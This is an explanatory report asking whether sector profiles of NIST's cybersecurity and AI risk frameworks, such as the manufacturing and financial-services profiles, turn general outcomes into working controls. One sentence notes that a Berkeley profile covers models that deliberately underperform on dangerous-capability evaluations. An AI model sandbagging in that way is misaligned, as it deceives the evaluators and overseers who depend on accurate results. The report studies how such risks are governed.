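# Do sector profiles of general AI safety frameworks improve deployed practice?

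## Frameworks, profiles, controls and crosswalks

A risk management framework is a general document that lists what an organization should achieve in handling some kind of risk. The best-known American ones come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST published a framework for cybersecurity in 2014 and another for artificial intelligence in 2023. Both address organizations of every size and industry, so a bank, a hospital and a water utility all get the same guidance. Industry bodies and government agencies have tried to make this guidance more specific by writing sector profiles. A sector profile adapts a framework to one industry by selecting some of its contents, ranking them, and sometimes adding more.

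Supporters expect this rewriting to turn broad aims into things people do, while sceptics expect only another document and a spreadsheet relating it to the earlier ones. For AI, the dispute is about deployed practice, meaning how organizations test and monitor AI systems in use, when they limit or override them, and whether they ever withdraw one. Sector profiles for AI are only now appearing, so most of the evidence on whether profiles change anything comes from cybersecurity, where they go back about a decade.

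### The two NIST frameworks

In February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to lead work on a voluntary set of standards and practices for critical infrastructure, which became the Cybersecurity Framework. Critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors, including dams, banking and food, whose failure would damage the country's security, economy or public health. NIST released the first version in February 2014 and version 1.1 in April 2018, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. With version 2.0, NIST (2024) dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title and addressed the framework to organizations of all kinds.

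The central part of the framework, the Core, is a hierarchy with six functions at the top: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. These are divided into 22 categories, which are divided into 106 subcategories, each with a code that marks its place. For instance, PR.DS-11, in the data security category of the Protect function, is "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." Subcategories are the smallest numbered statements in the framework and can more plainly be called outcomes.

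NIST says the outcomes "are not a checklist of actions to perform" and that their order implies no ranking. Methods are in separate online material, where NIST keeps examples of implementation and pointers to other standards. An organization can also rate the rigor of its own risk management on a scale that NIST calls Tiers, but these add no outcomes.

NIST built its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on January 26, 2023, on the same pattern. The framework has four functions and 72 subcategories. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organization. Map is for identifying risks in the setting where a system will run, Measure for assessing and tracking them, and Manage for deciding which risks to reduce, avoid or accept. NIST describes the framework as voluntary and "non-sector-specific". The agency is now revising it, partly to follow an instruction in the White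 House's July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

Both frameworks are voluntary in the sense that NIST cannot compel a company to use them, but other authorities can. President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST acknowledges that organizations may use the framework because of government mandates.

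Nearly every outcome in both frameworks is a passive sentence that doesn't say who should act. For example, backups "are created". Outcome Map 1.5 in the AI framework reads, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company that documents a very high risk tolerance meets that outcome as fully as one that documents a low one. The frameworks are worded this way because they are meant for every organization, and any person, deadline or threshold that NIST named would be wrong for some.

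### Profiles for one organization, for a sector and for a technology

A profile adapts a framework to a given use by selecting, ranking or adding to its outcomes. Profiles differ widely in who writes them and who reads them.

An organization can write a profile for itself, which the Cybersecurity Framework calls an Organizational Profile. It contains a Current Profile, a Target Profile, or both. The Current Profile records the outcomes the organization is achieving or trying to achieve, and the Target Profile records the outcomes it has chosen to aim for. NIST describes five steps for using them. The organization sets the scope, gathers information, fills in the profile, compares current with target to produce an action plan, and carries out the plan. The scope can be the entire organization or something as narrow as ransomware attacks on its financial systems. The first four steps produce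 only documents, so nothing changes on a server or a factory floor until the organization carries out the plan.

A sector profile addresses many organizations at once. NIST treats it as a type of Community Profile, a published baseline of outcomes for organizations that share an interest. In a draft guide to writing Community Profiles, NIST (2024) describes a life cycle of planning, development, use and maintenance. The running example here is the Manufacturing Profile. Its latest draft, *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Manufacturing Profile* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2025), comes from a team at NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. A manufacturer can base its own Target Profile on the sector profile, and can also depart from it. Slides from a NIST workshop (2024) present this as an advantage because organizations can explain where and why they deviate, and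 the discussion has a common starting point. It also means that someone at the factory has to adapt the guidance a second time, from the sector to that factory, before using it.

Other Community Profiles cover a threat or technology across the industries it affects. NIST has published one for ransomware. The *National Law Review* reported that in December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to security problems created by AI. NIST issued a Generative AI Profile for its AI framework in July 2024. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley wrote another, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, for the large models that underlie many products. They address mainly the developers of such models and warn that the profile does not contain all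 the guidance that particular industries may need.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge letters with a language model. A technology profile may have shaped what the model's developer did before release, but a sector profile for hospitals would have to affect whether the hospital checks the letters and who can switch the tool off. A technology profile could therefore succeed completely with a handful of developers and leave hospital practice unchanged. The critical infrastructure profile that NIST announced in a concept note in April 2026 falls between the two types, since it addresses the operators of AI systems, but in many sectors.

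### Controls, control objectives and crosswalks

A control is a safeguard that operates in an organization and that somebody can check, such as a required approval or a test before release. A control objective states what a control must achieve, in more detail than an outcome but less than the control itself.

Manage 2.4, an outcome in the AI framework, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to disengage or deactivate AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use. For a hospital that runs a model to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a control objective under that outcome might be that staff can take the model out of service within 15 minutes of a confirmed malfunction, on any shift. The control would be the arrangement for meeting that objective: the on-duty informatics nurse has the authority and the password to disable the alerts, and the hospital rehearses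 the shutdown every quarter and records the timings. The financial sector's AI framework, which the next section describes, consists largely of control objectives.

People in the field often use "control" more loosely than this. NIST Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security safeguards, calls its entries controls, though each is a description that might never be implemented. An entry becomes a control in the sense that matters for practice when an organization puts it into operation.

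A crosswalk is a table that pairs the items of one document with related items of another. The draft Manufacturing Profile contains one in its last column, which lists the entries in the Special Publication 800-53 catalogue that relate to each outcome. The outcome on backups has two entries, CP-06 and CP-09, which give a useful pointer to a reader who wants to know what to do about backups. ID.IM-01, on identifying improvements from evaluations, has 37, and it is hard to see how anyone could use so many. Most of the Govern function has no entries. Stouffer and colleagues explain that the relevant ones are spread across all twenty families of the catalogue and the list would have been too long.

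Crosswalks save labor because a company that already keeps records for one standard can use the table to find which of them bear on another. But the pairing only describes how two texts relate, and it would be true even if no company made backups. (The section on crosswalks covers the formal vocabulary for different kinds of pairing.) A mapping exercise is work that ends in such a table, or in a completed questionnaire, and changes no control. In practice, it is hard to identify while it is under way because it looks the same as the first four steps of NIST's own procedure.

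### What tailoring consists of

Turning a framework into a profile is usually called tailoring. Tailoring covers several operations, and a profile may contain one or more of them.

The simplest is selecting outcomes, which includes leaving some out. Stouffer and colleagues give advice on protecting identity assertions (the messages one system sends another to confirm a user's identity) only for manufacturing systems whose failure would be severe. For less critical systems the entry is "None". This selection saves a small factory some effort, and it requires a judgment that could not be made in the general framework.

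The writers can then rank what remains. In its quick-start guide to Organizational Profiles, NIST calls prioritization "The Defining Feature of a Profile", reasoning that priorities show which parts of a security program deserve more or fewer resources. The draft Cyber AI Profile gives each subcategory a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), according to *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Barrett and colleagues instead set a short list of steps as the minimum for anyone who uses their profile. One of these steps is to go through the rest of the list before every major decision to proceed with developing or deploying a model.

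Making an outcome more specific takes the most knowledge of the industry. Vulnerability scanning is routine in an office network, but on a production line its traffic can disturb the machines, so Stouffer and colleagues recommend it only where it is "safe and feasible" and suggest that plants schedule intrusive tests for planned outages. They also ask plants to list the actions a worker may take without logging in, such as hitting the emergency stop, and point out that a sprinkler system can be a hazard in some plants. A reader of the general framework who had not worked in a factory would not think of any of this. Barrett and colleagues also make the outcome on risk tolerances more specific. NIST asks only that an organization determine and document its tolerances, but the Berkeley profile calls for thresholds set "to prevent unacceptable risks", which rules out at least the most obvious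 way to meet the outcome while ignoring its purpose.

Adding new material is a different operation because it lengthens the list. NIST acknowledges that its subcategories "are not exhaustive". Barrett and colleagues expanded their guidance to cover models that deliberately underperform when evaluators test them for dangerous abilities, but they placed it under existing outcomes. The banks went further and added new outcomes in their own cybersecurity profile.

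Scaling adjusts the demands to an organization's size or to the risk it carries. The Manufacturing Profile uses three impact levels, low, moderate and high, from a federal standard for classifying information systems. An incident that would cost more than 25 percent of revenue points to high impact, more than 5 percent to moderate, and anything less to low. The draft also sorts by product. Plastic molding is an example of low impact and car production of moderate, while food, drugs, petrochemicals and utilities are high. Each level includes the demands of the levels below it, unless the text specifies otherwise.

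Finally, a profile can specify acceptable evidence, meaning the record or test result that would satisfy an examiner that a control exists and works. The table in the Manufacturing Profile has columns for the outcome, impact level, recommendations and references, but none for evidence. A plant manager who followed the recommendations would have to work out alone what evidence to keep.

### One outcome at three levels

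The outcome on backups, PR.DS-11, shows what the tailoring amounts to on the page.

At the low level the guidance begins "Protect, maintain, and test backups for manufacturing system data". The verbs are almost the same as in the original outcome, but the guidance adds a list of examples, including software, configuration settings, documentation, operational control limits and set points (the values a controller is meant to hold, such as the temperature of an oven). The list is useful because an IT department used to office systems might back up the documents and software but forget the set points. The plant could then restart its machines after a failure, but they would lack the values they need to run properly.

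At the moderate level, Stouffer and colleagues add the instruction "Verify the reliability and integrity of backups periodically". They also want the plant to coordinate its testing with stakeholders in the organization and to keep copies at a geographically separate site with comparable safeguards.

The high level also requires the plant to "Conduct restorations from backup data as part of testing", so confirming that a backup exists is not enough. The plant must also keep critical backup information offline as well as offsite, so that an attacker who has got into the network cannot reach it.

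By the draft's examples, a brewery should rehearse restorations but a plastic-molding shop doesn't need to, whereas the general framework has the same sentence for both.

### Telling a control from a row in a table

Unlike an entry in a mapping table, a control specifies who must act, what they must do, what triggers the action or how often it happens, and what evidence could show failure. The evidence matters most, because if no possible record would count as a failure, neither an examiner nor the organization's own managers can detect one.

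Here are the answers for the outcome on backups, with an invented plant procedure at the bottom for comparison.

| Text | Actor | Action | Trigger or frequency | Evidence that could show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework outcome PR.DS-11 | None | Create, protect, maintain and test backups | None | None |
| Crosswalk entry (CP-06, CP-09) | None | None | None | None |
| Manufacturing Profile, low | None | Protect, maintain and test backups of listed kinds of data | None | None named, though a missing kind of data would be noticeable |
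| Manufacturing Profile, moderate | None; stakeholders take part in testing | Verify backups; keep copies at a second site | "Periodically" | None named, though an absent second site would be obvious |
| Manufacturing Profile, high | None | Restore data from backup; keep critical copies offline | "As part of testing" | None named, though a restoration can visibly fail |
| Invented plant procedure | The control engineer for the line | Restore the controller's program and set points to a spare unit | First week of each quarter | A signed log with the restoration time and any set point that did not match |

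The profile text becomes more like a control as the level rises, but it is not specific enough to be one at any level. The word "periodically" is a typical gap, since a plant that last checked its backups four years ago and intends to check them again has not clearly failed to comply. The requirement for restorations at the high level is much better, because an attempt to restore data either works or fails, but the text still doesn't specify who makes the attempt or how often.

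Other rows do better on some elements. At the moderate level, the guidance on changes to systems, ID.RA-07, is to "Review and authorize proposed changes prior to implementing them". This supplies an action and a trigger, and a change in the running system with no matching authorization would be evidence of failure, but it doesn't specify an actor. The row on access permissions has a clear trigger, since plants are to review a worker's privileges when that worker changes roles or leaves. One row in the Govern function specifies an actor, an executive committee with members from both the factory side and the IT side. By contrast, the guidance on staff training at the low level only repeats the framework's outcome word for word.

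The draft cannot fairly be faulted for this, because a profile for every manufacturer in the country cannot name the engineer on a given line. Stouffer and colleagues offer theirs as a supplement to existing standards and a guide for planning. But the test shows how much work is left to the reader. One measure of that work is the guide NIST produced to accompany an earlier edition of the Manufacturing Profile, which gives example policies and procedures for two kinds of plant, at the low level only. Its three volumes come to 730 pages, while the guidance tables in the 2025 draft take up about 46 pages for all three levels.

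The test is also limited because it applies to text. A procedure can name an engineer, a quarter and a log even if the engineer does not know about it. Only records, observation or a live test can establish whether a control operates.

### The argument for tailoring, in five premises

Adoption is an organization's stated or recorded use of a framework or profile. Implementation means putting into operation the controls that the framework or profile calls for. Symbolic adoption is adoption to gain outside approval, with little or no implementation.

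The argument that tailoring improves practice then needs five premises:

1. The profile adds usable content to what the general framework already contains.
2. Organizations in the sector adopt it.
3. Adoption changes the controls that those organizations operate.
4. The profile stays current as technology, threats and its parent framework change.
5. The changed controls reduce harm.

This report compares sector profiles with the general framework alone. If a bank adds an approval step after reading a profile, the step counts in the profile's favor only if the bank would not have added it anyway, under the general framework or under pressure from its insurer. This makes the first premise harder to satisfy than it looks. A profile made up of rows like the one on staff training would not satisfy it, however many companies signed up.

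Much of the promotional writing about frameworks confuses the second and third premises by treating adoption figures as evidence of effects. Suppose, for illustration, that half the firms in a sector adopted a profile and a third of those adopters changed any control as a result. The profile would then have changed something at only one firm in six, so a high rate of adoption can coexist with a small effect. Where the second premise holds and the third fails, either firms adopted the profile symbolically, or they did the mapping in good faith but ran out of time or money before changing any controls.

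The fourth premise concerns how long a profile stays current. A profile takes its numbering and much of its wording from a parent document, so each revision of the parent leaves the profile out of date. AI systems also change quickly, and advice that was usable when a committee agreed on it may not fit the products on sale two years later.

The fifth premise links changed practice to improved practice. Evidence for the first four premises would show only that profiles change practice. A profile could lead every hospital in a country to install the same control, and that control could still be useless or take staff away from something better.

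A separate argument for profiles doesn't depend on most of this chain. The NIST workshop slides list, among the purposes of a Community Profile, aligning requirements from several sources and reducing each organization's burden by sharing the work. A company that answers one questionnaire instead of four saves time even if none of its controls change. Whether it spends that time on security or AI oversight is a separate question, which falls under the premise that adoption changes controls.

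Regulators can strengthen or weaken the second and third premises. Regulator uptake is any use of a profile by an authority, from a mention in guidance to a binding requirement. The bank cybersecurity profile has the longest history of it. An agency that requires a profile, or accepts it in place of its own forms, gives organizations a reason to adopt it. A legislature can do the same with a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects organizations that can show they followed a named framework. If the agency keeps its own demands, the profile adds paperwork, and adoption is likely to suffer. The effect on controls depends on what the authority checks. Examiners who ask to see the restoration log push organizations toward implementation. If a completed questionnaire is enough to pass the examination or earn the safe harbor, the authority can raise adoption while removing the main reason to do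 anything more.

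## What the AI sector profiles contain

The argument for tailoring first assumes that a profile adds usable content. This premise is the easiest to check because it concerns only texts. Few such texts exist for AI. The financial sector completed a large profile of NIST's AI framework in February 2026, NIST has announced one for critical infrastructure, and health care has guidance and certification requirements that cover some of the same topics. The financial profile adds much detail to NIST's outcomes, but less of it is about finance than the title suggests, and each bank still has to decide who acts and by when.

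### The financial sector's framework

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework was released on February 19, 2026, along with a glossary of AI terms. Although it is titled a framework, it is a sector profile. It keeps NIST's four functions and their subcategories and adds a layer for financial firms. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, called it "an operationalization" of the NIST framework, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

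Many commentators call the AI framework Treasury's because the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced it. The work went through a public-private group that joined the coordinating council with a committee of financial regulators. NIST and more than 100 financial institutions took part. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the files and also maintains the banks' cybersecurity profile. The AI framework is voluntary.

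Treasury wants the framework to speed up AI adoption as well as make AI safer. It presented the two documents as support for "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI", and its chief AI officer expects them to help institutions "move faster". The framework could meet that adoption goal if banks deployed more AI with the same controls they have now. Treasury also planned four more resources, on subjects such as fraud and digital identity, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*.

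The framework has four parts. A questionnaire sorts firms by how far they have adopted AI. A spreadsheet, the Risk and Control Matrix, contains 230 control objectives, each with a statement of the risk it addresses and some guidance on implementation. A guidebook explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix. The Control Objective Reference Guide, which is more than 400 pages long, gives examples of controls and of evidence that they work.

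The most detailed public account of the matrix is KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with implementing it, so its descriptions are well informed but its praise is less reliable. KPMG counts 81 of the objectives in Govern, 47 in Map, 59 in Measure and 43 in Manage. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories, so each has on average a little over three objectives. Measure and Manage, the functions closest to deployed practice, together have 102 objectives, or 44 percent of the total.

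### How a bank finds its stage

Only firms that use AI heavily have to work through all 230 objectives. The questionnaire places each firm in one of four adoption stages, and the stage determines which objectives apply. Each stage adds objectives to those from the stage before. The counts below come from FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026), and the descriptions come from KPMG.

| Stage | Use of AI | Objectives that apply | New at this stage |
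|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions or business decisions; no in-house models | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks only; not external-facing, no sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Drives some outcomes but not critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data or in-house models | 230 | 37 |

The number of objectives increases most when an institution, such as a credit union, moves from almost no AI to a few low-risk tools. It rises from 21 to 126, more than half the full list.

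The questionnaire covers six dimensions: business impact, governance, deployment model, use of third-party AI, organizational goals, and the sensitivity of the data. For each stage, it has one statement per dimension. A firm starts with the statements for Embedded, works downward, and stops at the first stage where any of the six statements describes it. Its stage is therefore the highest one it matches on any dimension. A bank that is cautious in five dimensions and advanced in the sixth gets the stage of the sixth, which at least prevents it from offsetting its riskiest use of AI with caution elsewhere.

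FTI works through the example of a hypothetical mid-sized bank with two AI tools, a chatbot that directs customers to the right help desk and company-wide access to ChatGPT. FTI thinks Embedded and Evolving "probably don't fit", which would leave the bank at Minimal with 126 objectives. But staff may be using ChatGPT to summarize loan applications or draft letters to clients without the bank knowing, so FTI advises the bank to class itself as Evolving, which adds 67 objectives. KPMG's summary also suggests that the bank is above Minimal, because it describes AI at that stage as not external-facing and this bank's chatbot talks to customers. FTI calls the questionnaire "a subjective assessment". If a consultancy and a contributor to the framework can leave room for doubt about a bank with two tools, real banks will disagree with each other too.

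FTI also found an ordering problem. A firm must know where it uses AI before it can answer the questionnaire, but building that inventory is itself part of the framework, under subcategory GV-1.6, which has six objectives. FTI sensibly recommends making a rough inventory first and improving it later. This suggests that the first change the framework could cause in a bank is the discovery of AI tools nobody had recorded.

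A deeper limitation is that the financial framework assigns one stage to the whole firm rather than to each AI system. The Manufacturing Profile is stricter for systems whose failure would do more damage, so one company can treat two production lines differently. In the financial framework, a bank with one model making credit decisions and fifty drafting meeting notes has a single stage, Embedded, and its staff must use their own judgment to decide which of the 230 objectives matter for the note-taking tools. FTI does this for an imaginary bank, matching the objectives on vendor agreements and performance monitoring to the chatbot, and those on acceptable use and data retention to ChatGPT.

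### One outcome followed down to its evidence

The first subcategory in NIST's AI framework, Govern 1.1, is "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." The financial framework repeats this sentence word for word and lists at least six control objectives under it.

KPMG reproduces the first of these, GV-1.1.1, in full. The organization is to identify and monitor the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply to it, and to build them into the policies, procedures and operations that govern its AI. It should also update its governance documents, bring its operations into line with them, and keep checking its compliance as the requirements change. Another objective, GV-1.1.3, covers procedures for validating that AI systems comply with the law, including audits and impact assessments. GV-1.1.6 covers how long the bank keeps data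 and what happens to that data over its lifetime.

This is more specific than NIST's sentence. A bank could "understand" and "document" the law in a memo that its engineers never read, whereas GV-1.1.1 extends to operations and GV-1.1.3 to audits. But NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory. Its suggestions for Govern 1.1, as reprinted by myctrl.tools, include keeping up with the legal requirements of one's industry, aligning risk management with them, and maintaining policies for training staff about them. Compared with the Playbook, GV-1.1.1 adds contracts and the verification of compliance. These are real additions, but smaller than a comparison with NIST's sentence alone would suggest.

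According to KPMG, the Reference Guide adds five example controls and four examples of what it calls "effective evidence" for every objective. That comes to 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence, at a little under two pages per objective. KPMG warns that the examples are illustrative and that following them does not guarantee that a regulator will be satisfied.

Evidence examples are valuable because they change what a bank has to produce. A hypothetical example for GV-1.1.1 is a dated register of new rules that lists the policy each rule changed and who changed it. If a rule had been in the register for a year with no policy or name listed, the failure would be visible. The Manufacturing Profile contains nothing comparable. The Reference Guide is the strongest evidence in the financial framework that tailoring adds usable content.

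The guide cannot determine how much evidence is enough for a given system. This becomes harder to judge as banks start to use AI agents, which take actions on their own. The paper *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats evidence as what general frameworks and sector control catalogues still leave unspecified.

### Ten objectives put to the control test

The test in the previous section checks for an actor, an action, a trigger or frequency, and evidence that could show failure. The law firm Taft published summaries of ten of the 230 objectives in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), and these provide a small sample for the test.

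| Objective | Action | Trigger or frequency | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1.1 | Build legal and contractual requirements into policies and operations | Implied in the full text: a change in requirements | A policy that conflicts with current law |
| Govern 1.1.3 | Implement procedures to validate legal compliance, including audits | None | No procedure or no audit |
| Govern 1.2.3 | Develop an acceptable use policy | None | No policy |
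| Govern 6.1.1 | Establish processes for selecting outside AI products | None | No process |
| Map 4.1.1 | Document processes for handling legal risks | None | No document |
| Map 4.1.3 | Tell stakeholders about legal risks and changes in law | Implied: a newly found risk or a new rule | A known risk that nobody passed on |
| Map 5.2.2 | Engage stakeholders and develop action plans | None | Unclear |
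| Measure 2.10.1 | Examine privacy risks and record the results; set up ways to manage incidents | Implied: the examination is "initial" | No recorded results |
| Measure 2.10.3 | Establish procedures for consent and for requests about personal data | None | No procedure |
| Manage 3.1.5 | Monitor risks from third-party resources, including contracts | None | Unclear |

None of the ten objectives passes. The actor in every row is "the organization", so the table has no column for it. Three objectives (Govern 1.1.1, Map 4.1.3 and Measure 2.10.1) would pass if the test did not require a specific actor and accepted an implied trigger. No row has a deadline or a frequency. On a literal reading, a bank could satisfy four of the ten (Govern 1.2.3, Govern 6.1.1, Map 4.1.1 and Measure 2.10.3) by writing a policy or procedure and never applying it.

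The sample probably makes the matrix look worse than it is in some respects. Taft chose only ten of the 230 objectives, and chose ones that lawyers can help with, so paperwork is bound to be prominent. Taft also shortened the wording. For GV-1.1.1, the only one of the ten that KPMG prints in full, Taft left out the sentence containing the trigger. FTI lists other objectives that are closer to running systems, covering performance monitoring in production (MS-2.4.1), incident response (MG-4.1.6) and human supervision of AI (GV-3.2.1). A sample from that part of the matrix might do better on evidence.

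The framework would probably not do better at specifying who should act. KPMG describes it as role-agnostic, with no "role-specific instructions". The drafters had a good reason for this, because a community bank might have one person doing the jobs of four departments at a national bank. But every bank then has to assign each objective to someone before it can start work on it.

A control objective should also be expected to fail the test, because it is by definition less specific than a control. A fairer test is to compare how much work each framework leaves a bank to do. A bank starting from the financial framework clearly has less left to do than one starting from NIST's, because it has five example controls to copy from.

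Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, make a stronger claim in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. They write that the framework is "not another governance checklist" and that many of its controls map to "specific system behaviors, ownership assignments, and evidence artifacts". They report that its objectives cover bias testing, independent validation, detecting drift (a gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change) and tracing data back to its source. Their own recommendations go beyond these objectives and include automated tests before deployment to check that a bank's models have not memorized client data that someone could extract.

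Some of the specificity in their account comes from Mushahwar and Rippe, who list questions they expect bank examiners to ask, including who owns a control, what system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. These questions are close to the elements of the control test, and the ten objectives above cover hardly any of them. The two lawyers indirectly concede this when they warn that institutions treating the framework as "a documentation refresh will struggle", which implies that a bank can treat it that way. The section on regulators discusses whether examiners will ask such questions, though the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), has written its own AI framework for examiners, with illustrative controls.

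None of the ten objectives mentions banking, and a hospital or a university could adopt the whole list unchanged. Legal topics may be more generic than most, and the matrix does draw on financial sources, including the American supervisors' guidance on model risk and Singapore's guidelines on AI in finance. Mushahwar and Rippe also connect its fairness objectives to the laws on credit discrimination. But none of the ten objectives is as specific to its sector as the Manufacturing Profile's warning that a vulnerability scan can disturb a production line. If much of the matrix would apply equally well in other sectors, it is useful mainly because it is longer and more detailed than NIST's framework, and NIST could have provided most of the benefit by writing a more detailed framework for everyone.

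### A health-care requirement with dates

Health care has no profile of the AI framework on the scale of the banks' profile. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued joint guidance in September 2025. The guidance is broad, and its seven elements include governance, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events.

HITRUST, which grew out of health care and certifies security programs, has drafted a more exact AI requirement that covers nearly the same ground as Govern 1.1. An organization would have to assess its compliance with the laws on developing and deploying AI, including its liability for harmful or infringing outputs, before it deploys a system and at least once a year afterwards.

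That timing lets an assessor identify a failure by comparing dates. If a system went live in March and its legal assessment is dated June, the hospital has failed the requirement, and the assessor doesn't have to judge whether it "understands" the law. HITRUST also splits each requirement into numbered elements, so an organization can pass on the assessment itself but fail on repeating it annually. The actor is again "the organization", but this wording does better than any of the ten financial objectives on the other three parts of the test.

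Exact timing does not guarantee much action, however. In a companion requirement on the data used to train and prompt AI systems, HITRUST again requires an assessment before use and then at least annually, but it leaves action on the results to the organization's discretion, "if deemed necessary". It would be hard to fault a hospital that assessed its data on schedule, never found action necessary, and left its AI unchanged.

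HITRUST's requirement is more specific about time than the financial framework, but no more specific about its sector. It would suit a bank as well as a hospital, and it contains nothing about clinicians overriding a recommendation or a patient's chart going to the wrong model.

### The critical infrastructure profile is still a plan

NIST's own sector work on AI is at an earlier stage. On April 7, 2026, the agency released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) promise that the profile will highlight "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" for organizations at any level of expertise, but the note contains no such steps. They close by asking industry for use cases, common points of confusion and gaps in practical guidance, so NIST was still collecting material for the steps. NIST appears not to have released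 a draft by early December 2026.

The note does show where sector knowledge might enter. Sheh and Stanley list eight kinds of AI system and features that would make each more trustworthy. Plant monitoring systems, for example, should be "monitored for changes in the environment outside verified regions of validity". If a model learned to recognize problems in a pump running between 20 and 60 degrees, it should not be trusted at 80, and a monitor should detect when the temperature leaves the verified range. Autonomous vehicles should have deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always produce the same response to the same inputs. An optimization system should degrade gracefully in bad conditions and alert a human supervisor.

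Engineers could turn each of these into a control fairly directly. The pump example already has an action and a trigger, and needs only an operator's name, a temperature range and a log. None of Taft's ten financial objectives is tied as closely to a particular machine.

The plan's broad scope and its reliance on indirect effects may limit how specific the finished profile can be. The profile is meant for all the critical infrastructure sectors, so the same text will have to serve a dam, a food processor and a telephone network. Sheh and Stanley intend much of its effect to come from helping operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. This could work well where an operator buys its AI, since a utility can change what it will run by putting a fail-safe requirement in the purchase contract, if it has the bargaining power to insist.

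### Documents organized by technology

NIST has gone further with profiles for particular technologies. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the Generative AI Profile of July 2024 identifies twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than 200 actions under the four functions, a number comparable to the banks' 230 objectives. Under Govern 1.1, the profile calls for organizations to align their generative AI with applicable law, including privacy and copyright law. This narrows the outcome by subject but does not specify who should act or when. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) describes both NIST's framework and this profile as intentionally leaving implementation details to organizations.

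The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 mainly ranks outcomes by the three priority levels described in the previous section. This ranking helps a security team with a limited budget decide where to begin, but it doesn't explain how to achieve each outcome. NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists more specific, risk-based guidance and aids such as worked use cases among the main themes of the discussion.

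At the same workshop, NIST gave an update on a different kind of document, a set of control overlays for securing AI systems. An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular use by selecting entries, adjusting them and adding guidance. NIST's overlays will adapt Special Publication 800-53, the security catalogue whose entries appear in the Manufacturing Profile's crosswalk.

An overlay starts closer to a working control than a profile of outcomes does. In the backup example, the matching catalogue entry, CP-09, has blanks that the organization must fill in for which system components it backs up and how often. An optional addition to the entry has another blank for how often the organization tests the copies. An overlay can fill in these blanks for everyone, or at least narrow the choice, while the writers of a profile would first have to work out which details need to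 be specified.

The catalogue also comes with a companion volume of assessment procedures. For each entry, these specify which records an assessor should examine, whom to interview and what to test, so part of the evidence needed is already defined when a control is applied to AI. Federal agencies already select controls from the catalogue, put them into operation and have them assessed. An agency that reviews access to its databases every quarter can add the files containing a model's weights to the same review, which is a small change to a process that already has an owner and a schedule.

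MITRE, the nonprofit that helped write the Manufacturing Profile, took this approach in April 2025. Its *SAFEAI Full Report* follows the steps agencies use to prepare, select and assess controls, and identifies which catalogue entries AI affects.

Some catalogue entries are weak. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of 1,534 items, has an entry on switching AI off, *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, that nearly copies NIST's outcome Manage 2.4. It improves on NIST's version by requiring an organization to define criteria for the decision as well as who is responsible for it. But it has no blank for how quickly the shutdown must happen and no test that the shutdown works. Calling a sentence a control and numbering it does not add to what a hospital must do when its sepsis model fails.

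An agency can also fill in a blank badly and still complete the entry, for example by choosing to test its backups every ten years. NIST's planned overlays are about security, so they should help protect models from theft and tampering. They will be much less useful to a bank whose model works as designed but turns down the wrong applicants.

### The case for general wording

NIST's drafters deliberately used general wording. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* gives the usual justification, that outcomes still apply as the technology changes. A control written in 2023 for a model that classified loan applications might make no sense in 2026 for an agent that negotiates with customers, but an outcome about understanding legal requirements applies to both. General wording also suits firms of very different sizes. A national bank can reasonably be required to have a separate team validate every model,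 but a credit union with nine employees could not comply.

Both points are correct, and the people who asked for more specific guidance at NIST's January workshop knew about the drawback. Megas and colleagues report that the profile's stability over time was another theme of that discussion.

But only some parts of a control go out of date quickly, such as advice tied to a technology and numerical thresholds for what a model can do. HITRUST's requirement to assess a system before deployment and every year after that doesn't refer to any particular technology. It would have made sense for a credit-scoring model in 1995 and will probably make sense for whatever banks are using in ten years, although a year may prove too long between assessments when a supplier updates its model every month. Much the same is true of naming a role. Both the credit union and the national bank have a "person who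 approved the system for use," even if that person also has other duties. Drafters could have specified timing and responsibility in most of the ten financial objectives without making them go out of date any sooner.

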